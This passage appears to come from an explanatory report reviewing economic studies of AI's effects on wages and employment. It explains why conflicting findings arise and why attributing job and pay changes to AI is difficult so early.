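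The pattern of losses is also odd. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* puts the shortfall at 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant effect in the highest-paid quarter. According to Smith, it reached 24.3% in service occupations, which include waiters and childcare workers, though this figure rests on only 239 observations. AI can do little of a waiter's work, so the method may be picking up something else, such as the end of the post-pandemic pay boom in low-wage jobs.

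Even if the Apollo result is correct, it could explain little of the national fall in real wages. It applies to 5.8 million workers, or about 3.7% of the labour force. If their pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been, and they earn about as much as other people, average pay across the economy is about 0.25% lower (0.037 × 0.067). That loss built up over two years, whereas real hourly pay fell 0.7% in the year to September 2026.

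British data give another reason to doubt that AI is the cause. Smith reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that pay in exposed occupations had also fallen behind in Britain, but starting in about 2019, well before ChatGPT. The best paid fell furthest behind, the opposite of Apollo's finding. The think tank suggests that weak productivity growth and a rising minimum wage could explain the pattern. A higher minimum wage lifts pay in shops and care homes, so office pay falls behind even if office work hasn't changed. Azar and colleagues found no such trend in the United States before 2022.

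Pay in exposed jobs can also fall behind because the money saved on cheaper software raises demand for other workers, according to Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute. He is cited in *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a CNBC report. In the same article, Daron Acemoglu says he sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group. But he expects AI's effects to eventually appear more in lower wages than in lost jobs, because American workers have a weak safety net and change jobs often.

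### Studies that find no fall, or faster growth

Davis finds no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022 across 205 occupations. Human Progress describes an analysis by the fund manager Vanguard in which real wages and employment grew faster in the most exposed occupations. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) reports that advertised pay in exposed roles has risen 46% since 2021, mostly benefiting experienced workers. The 46% figure is weak evidence of AI's effect on pay because it includes the hiring boom before ChatGPT.

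Davis and Azar's team can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose pay rises 12% for programmers at software firms, 17% for their colleagues and 7% for everyone else in the country. Davis's method would show the programmers ahead of the average worker, while Azar's would show them behind their colleagues. The comparison with colleagues is the better test of whether AI has weakened demand for programmers, since it removes the effect of anything that lifts pay across the software industry. The comparison with the whole country better shows whether programmers have become worse off than other people, and so far they don't seem to have.

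### Textbook knowledge and experience

AI can raise experienced workers' pay while making it harder for beginners to enter the field. The explanation again relies on the difference between codified (textbook) knowledge and tacit knowledge gained through practice.

A tax adviser might spend 10 hours a week looking up rules and 30 hours advising clients. If AI cuts the time she spends looking up rules to two hours, she can advise clients for 38 hours, or 27% more. Her trainee might spend 30 hours a week looking up rules, and AI can now do most of that work cheaply. If there are enough clients, the firm can afford to pay the adviser more, but it has less reason to hire another trainee. Davis describes textbook tasks as the part of a beginner's job that takes expertise, whereas for an experienced worker they are the part that doesn't.

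Davis tested this by calculating each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds that of new workers. The median is 40%. It is below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. A high premium suggests that people learn something valuable through practice. The table shows how annual wage growth differed in occupations with one standard deviation more AI exposure.

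| Experience premium | Difference in annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 points |
| Median (40%) | −0.05 points, not significant |
| 90th percentile | +0.2 points |

This is the pattern the explanation predicts, but the effects are small, adding up to less than 1% over three years. The experience premium is also an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge. A lawyer may earn more with age because she has gained loyal clients, not because she knows more.

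Azar and colleagues found that pay fell most in junior positions, which fits the same explanation. The Stanford payroll records fit it only partly. Starting pay rose slightly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs, but people who stayed in those jobs, many of them experienced, got smaller raises than people in other jobs.

An exposure score doesn't show whether AI takes over the hard part of a job or the easy part, and this can decide whether pay rises or falls. David Autor and Neil Thompson, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed over 40 years. 凤凰网 gives their figures:

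| | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Autor and Thompson argue that automating a job's simple tasks raises pay because fewer people can do the work that remains, while automating its expert tasks lowers pay because more people can do the job. If AI is automating simple tasks in some occupations and expert tasks in others, average pay in exposed jobs could stay the same while many individual workers gain or lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the small changes in their data.

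People in the same job can also fare differently. The Minneapolis Fed considers a job that involves both analysing records and dealing with customers. If AI takes over the analysis, workers who were best at it are likely to move to other jobs and earn less. Colleagues who were better with customers are more likely to stay and get raises.

### Which pay figures would change first

Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, who would resent it and might leave. They can more easily offer new recruits less or give smaller raises for a few years. Any effect of AI on pay should therefore appear first in work priced job by job, then in advertised and starting pay, and only later in an occupation's average pay.

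Freelancers have the least protection. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) summarises research on the freelance platform Upwork. The research found that orders fell 2% and pay fell 5% in the most affected occupations after ChatGPT's release. Higher-skilled freelancers saw larger falls, so experience did not protect them as it seems to protect employees.

| Pay measure | When it can change | Evidence for exposed jobs |
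|---|---|---|
| Freelance pay | With each contract | 5% lower soon after ChatGPT's release |
| Advertised pay | With each vacancy | 8.7% lower by 2026 in Revelio's data |
| Young recruits' starting pay | With each hire | No clear link in ADP's payroll records |
| Pay of people who stay in a job | Usually once a year | Slightly slower growth in ADP's records, no effect of chatbot use in Denmark |
| Average pay in an occupation | Slowly | 4.9% lower within industries, no link across the economy |

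The faster measures conflict. Revelio's data show a fall, but Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) finds that advertised pay for software developers rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, the same as for all jobs. Meng and Chen used Census Bureau records to study what young recruits earn once they have settled into a job. Relative to older recruits, young recruits' earnings in exposed industries fell about 2.7% behind those in other industries, but the likely range runs from a 6% fall to a 1% gain.

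Slow pay adjustment could explain a delay of a year or two in AI's effect on earnings, but this explanation becomes less convincing with time. Employers can also cut real pay by giving raises smaller than inflation. In Denmark, most workers in the exposed occupations negotiate pay every year. Humlum and Vestergaard found no more effect on software developers, who bargain individually, than on teachers, whose unions bargain for them. They conclude that rigid wages alone can't explain why earnings haven't changed. Workers may also be overestimating how much time chatbots save, or accepting easier work instead of higher pay.

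Official wage data over the next year should help settle the disagreement. Official wage growth tends to follow advertised pay by about seven months, so if advertised pay in exposed jobs had fallen by mid-2026, the data should show smaller raises for people already in those jobs by early 2027.

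## Why is it so hard to attribute changes to AI this early?

Another year of wage data may settle the argument about pay, but the number of jobs AI has eliminated or created will be harder to establish. Even the largest effects researchers have found are small compared with the whole economy, and nobody can observe the same economy without AI.

### A large effect on a small group

The Stanford payroll figures show how a steep fall can disappear in a total. In November 2022 the two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57% of the jobs of workers aged 22 to 25, and by June 2026 those jobs had shrunk by 11%. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the direct loss was at most

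0.57 × 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.006

or about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. The age group's net loss, after gains in less exposed occupations, was smaller still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 1.9% of the group's jobs, or less than 0.2% of all jobs in the sample.

Changes in unemployment are no easier to attribute to AI. Atkinson and Yamco's upper figure is a rise of 0.1 percentage points, which is a third of the margin of error for the monthly rate. Averaging over many months reduces sampling error but doesn't remove other influences. Unemployment fell by 0.6 points in the year to November 2026, which easily hides a rise of 0.1 due to AI.

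International comparisons have the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* finds no statistically significant effect of AI on national unemployment, but concludes that the short-run effects of language models can't be detected in national rates. Unemployment in the more exposed countries was also already following a different path before 2018. The lack of a clear effect in national totals is therefore only weak evidence that AI has had no effect, and it doesn't support the claim that AI has had one.

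### Why a gap is not a total

Comparisons of exposed jobs with other jobs can't supply the missing total. Suppose an economy would have 100 exposed jobs and 100 other jobs without AI:

| What AI does | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap | Change in all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves five people from exposed jobs to others | 95 | 105 | 10 | 0 |
| Removes ten exposed jobs | 90 | 100 | 10 | −10 |
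| Removes ten exposed jobs, but adds ten jobs of each kind | 100 | 110 | 10 | +10 |
| Removes ten exposed jobs, and ten more of each kind | 80 | 90 | 10 | −30 |

A study would find the same gap in every row. In the top row, exposed jobs fall by 5% and nobody is out of work. Jobs of both kinds could grow if cheaper products raise demand, or shrink if people who lose work spend less in shops and restaurants. Crane and Soto state that their study of programmers can't address such effects on demand across the economy. To tell which row is correct, an economist needs a model to estimate how many jobs there would be without AI.

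Meng and Chen point out that adding older workers to the comparison, which makes it a triple difference, can also mislead if young and older workers hold a different mix of exposed jobs. Suppose 80 of every 100 young workers in exposed jobs are programmers and 20 are accountants, while among older workers the numbers are reversed. A slump then removes 10% of programming jobs at every age and no accounting jobs. Exposed employment falls by 8% among the young and by 2% among older workers. The triple difference shows a loss of about six points specific to the young, although employers treated programmers of 24 and 44 alike.

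### One start date

The first interest rate rises, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, the tax change for research spending and ChatGPT's release all happened in 2022. Researchers can't fully separate their effects, even with millions of payroll records, because the records all cover the same few months.

It is hard to attribute falling wages to AI this early because AI is spreading at the same time as other economic changes that can also lower wages. More detailed wage data would measure the fall more precisely without showing what caused it. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs helps, because AI should affect the exposed jobs more. The comparison can mislead, though, if another change, such as a recession, also hits those jobs harder. Economists who study minimum wages have an easier task, because American states have raised theirs on many different dates.

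Using a single date to separate "before AI" from "after AI" is also a problem because AI spread and improved gradually. If the date is early and the effect came late, the "after" average includes months with no effect and understates the change. For example, if employment stayed at 100 until the end of 2024 and then dropped to 90, its average from December 2022 to June 2026 would be 95.8. A study that compared averages before and after ChatGPT would report a fall of about 4% instead of 10%.

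Researchers who look for the date that fits best risk finding patterns in noise. Someone who tries 20 combinations of dates, age groups and exposure scores should expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by chance. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they chose several comparisons after seeing their main results and did not adjust their margins of error for the number of comparisons.

### Firms that choose AI

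Firms adopt AI at different times, so studies of adoption depend less on a single date, but adopters already differed from other firms. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Technology Adoption*, found that American firms using AI, robotics, cloud computing and specialised software were large and growing faster before those technologies became widely available. If employment would have grown by 8% at such firms without AI and by 2% at others, and AI cuts the adopters' growth by three points, they still grow by 5%. Comparing them with other firms would then make AI appear to have created jobs, even though it slowed the adopters' growth.

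*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), a study from the payments company Ramp, linked AI spending at 21,559 American firms to records of their workforces. Employment at the heaviest spenders grew by roughly 10% after they adopted AI, and entry-level employment by 12%, while light spenders saw no significant change. But AI may not have caused this growth, because a start-up that has just raised money from investors may buy more AI and hire more people in the same month.

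Comparing each firm with its own past avoids some of this difficulty. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official Danish survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, then compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Two years later, employment at adopters had fallen 6% further below trend than at other firms, and by late 2025 the difference was 11%. It came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Employment was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7% below in others.

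This seems to contradict Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no such effect at Danish employers that encouraged chatbots. But their records ended in December 2024, before much of the gap had opened, and they studied only selected occupations. The method of Bonin and her colleagues could also exaggerate the loss. A firm that has grown by 20% a year to reach 60 employees would have 86 two years later if it stayed on that path. Growth often slows as a young firm matures, however. If this firm's growth slows to 10% a year, it will have only 73 employees, 16% below its earlier path, even if AI played no part. Comparing adopters with other firms corrects for this only if both groups slow down equally.

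Another solution is to study firms that got AI because of a decision made elsewhere. For *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) used 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to study foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI. A Polish subsidiary, for example, may get AI because its American parent chose it, regardless of business conditions in Poland. The junior share of the workforce fell at these affiliates compared with similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because senior jobs grew. Total employment may have risen slightly.

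Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at firms that adopted AI rose by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. At a firm that started with 40 juniors and 60 seniors, these changes would reduce the junior share of employment from 40% to 37.7%. About two thirds of that fall would come from the increase in seniors. A falling junior share can therefore greatly overstate the loss of junior jobs.

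The affiliate comparison still assumes that parents adopting AI aren't also changing their subsidiaries' hiring for other reasons. A parent that is reorganising may buy AI and also tell its subsidiaries to stop recruiting graduates, and the drop in recruitment would then look like an effect of AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, took a related approach, using AI adoption at similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. Their result covers all staff, so it could hide job losses among juniors.

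### Firms that stop hiring before they use AI

Bonin and her colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in Denmark's industries exposed to AI to firms that adopted it. Some of the rest could still be due to AI if other firms stopped hiring because they expected to use it later.

Executives expect larger effects than they have seen. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but firms predicted sizeable effects over the next three. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance expected AI to reduce employment slightly in the near term. Large companies mainly planned to cut routine clerical jobs, while small ones planned to add technical jobs.

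Suppose a law firm expects software to review contracts by 2026, so it stops recruiting trainees in 2024 and buys the software two years later. Its hiring falls two years before adoption and stays flat afterwards. A researcher would normally take the early fall as a sign that something other than AI caused it. If the study ended in 2025, the firm would count as a non-adopter, and its hiring cut would make hiring at the adopters look better by comparison.

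AI can be blamed for a fall at any date, because anticipation can explain one that comes before firms use AI, and impatience or slow budgets can explain one that comes after. Anticipation is a more convincing explanation when there is a record from the time, such as a budget that cancels next year's trainee posts because of planned software.

### Faults in the data

The CPS has no figures for October 2025. Crane and Soto fill the gap by interpolating between September and November. If the number of young programmers went from 100 in September to 94 in October and 98 in November, interpolation would put October at 99 and hide the dip. Meng and Chen find a relative decline among young workers in the same survey, over a period that began only three months before the gap.

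Small samples are a bigger problem. The CPS follows around 100,000 people, of whom perhaps 5,500 are in the labour force and aged 20 to 24. In a group that size, chance alone can move a share of 16% by more than a percentage point between two months. The fall that Atkinson and Yamco report is 0.9 points, so they average their figures over 12 months. Averaging reduces the noise but can make a sudden shock look like a gradual decline. If employment dropped by 12% overnight, a 12-month average would fall by about a point a month for a year.

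Revisions to jobs data can change the date of a turning point after researchers have already explained it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of new jobs for September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000. A commentator could have seen a recovery in the earlier figure, then blamed AI for the lower one.

The main ADP sample has no new firms, which could bias its results either way. Start-ups may be hiring the young programmers whom large companies turn away, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that applications to start businesses are well above their pre-pandemic level. But they also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller, more senior workforces, so the sample could miss part of AI's effect. Their results are similar when they let firms enter and leave the sample, though it still includes few very small firms.

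AI can also make job advertisements a less reliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to advertise more jobs that they are less serious about filling. If a firm used to advertise 10 jobs and fill all of them, but now advertises 12 and fills 8, its advertisements have risen by 20% while its hiring has fallen by 20%.

Exposure scores vary with the method used to calculate them. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* gives this as one reason why studies find positive, negative and neutral effects on employment. The job descriptions behind the scores can also be wrong. Crane and Soto found that the O*NET database had no programming score for software developers. An estimate based on its list of their tasks, which emphasises designing software and meeting clients,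 implied that developers did little programming. Crane and Soto overrode the estimate. Accepting it would have left the largest group of programmers out of their study.

The most widely used scores are also out of date, because they still count a job as unexposed if only AI newer than GPT-4 can handle it. Suppose AI has reduced employment by 12% in the jobs those scores count as exposed, and newer AI then reduces it by 4% in the comparison jobs. The measured gap shrinks from 12 points to eight even though AI's total effect has grown. Scores based on recent AI use avoid this problem, but if firms turn to AI where they were already short of money for staff, the jobs with the heaviest use will include many that would have shrunk anyway.

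### Designs that would do better

A randomized trial would give the clearest answer. Suppose an insurer with 200 branches gives AI tools to 100 of them, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. Each branch normally hires five juniors a year, so without any effect from AI, each half would hire about 500. Chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 60 hires, or 12%. The trial would therefore detect a fall as large as the 36% that Raymond and Dillon estimate for programmers, but it could miss a fall of 9%. It would also understate the effect if branches with AI sent their spare juniors to branches without it, which would then hire fewer people.

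Without a lottery, the next best option is to use a date that the firm did not choose, such as the dates of the contract reviews that Raymond and Dillon used. The firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied chose when to adopt AI. If a fall in sales led a company to recruit an AI specialist and shrink its graduate programme in the same quarter, it would produce the pattern they found.

Researchers also need a record of AI use from before the hiring decision. A manager who cut junior posts in 2025 may attribute the cuts to AI a year later because that has become a more acceptable explanation. Denmark's official survey of firms has included questions about AI every year since 2022, so Bonin and her colleagues could date adoption without relying on memory. A better record would also show which teams had the tools and what they used them for. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative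 AI* that total employment at French firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms. But a single firm-wide answer can't show whether the departments with junior jobs used AI.

Employers' records of unfilled posts would help most in explaining changes in young workers' employment. For example, three junior analysts might resign from different firms. The first firm closes the post because AI now drafts the reports, the second closes it because a client has left, and the third hires someone with ten years' experience instead. National statistics would show each case as one fewer young worker in an exposed job. Researchers could distinguish the cases if they had records of whether each firm advertised the post, whom it hired, and who or what took over the tasks. Meng and Chen want such records linked to earlier AI use, along with information on contracts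 and dismissals.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would want frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation, to learn how far such findings apply nationally. Adding each worker's occupation to the wage reports behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) would fill the largest gap, though the figures would still arrive months late.

Better-designed studies also take time, and AI changes while they run. A two-year trial that began in January 2027 would produce its first full results in 2029, and those results would show the effects of tools that many firms had already replaced.
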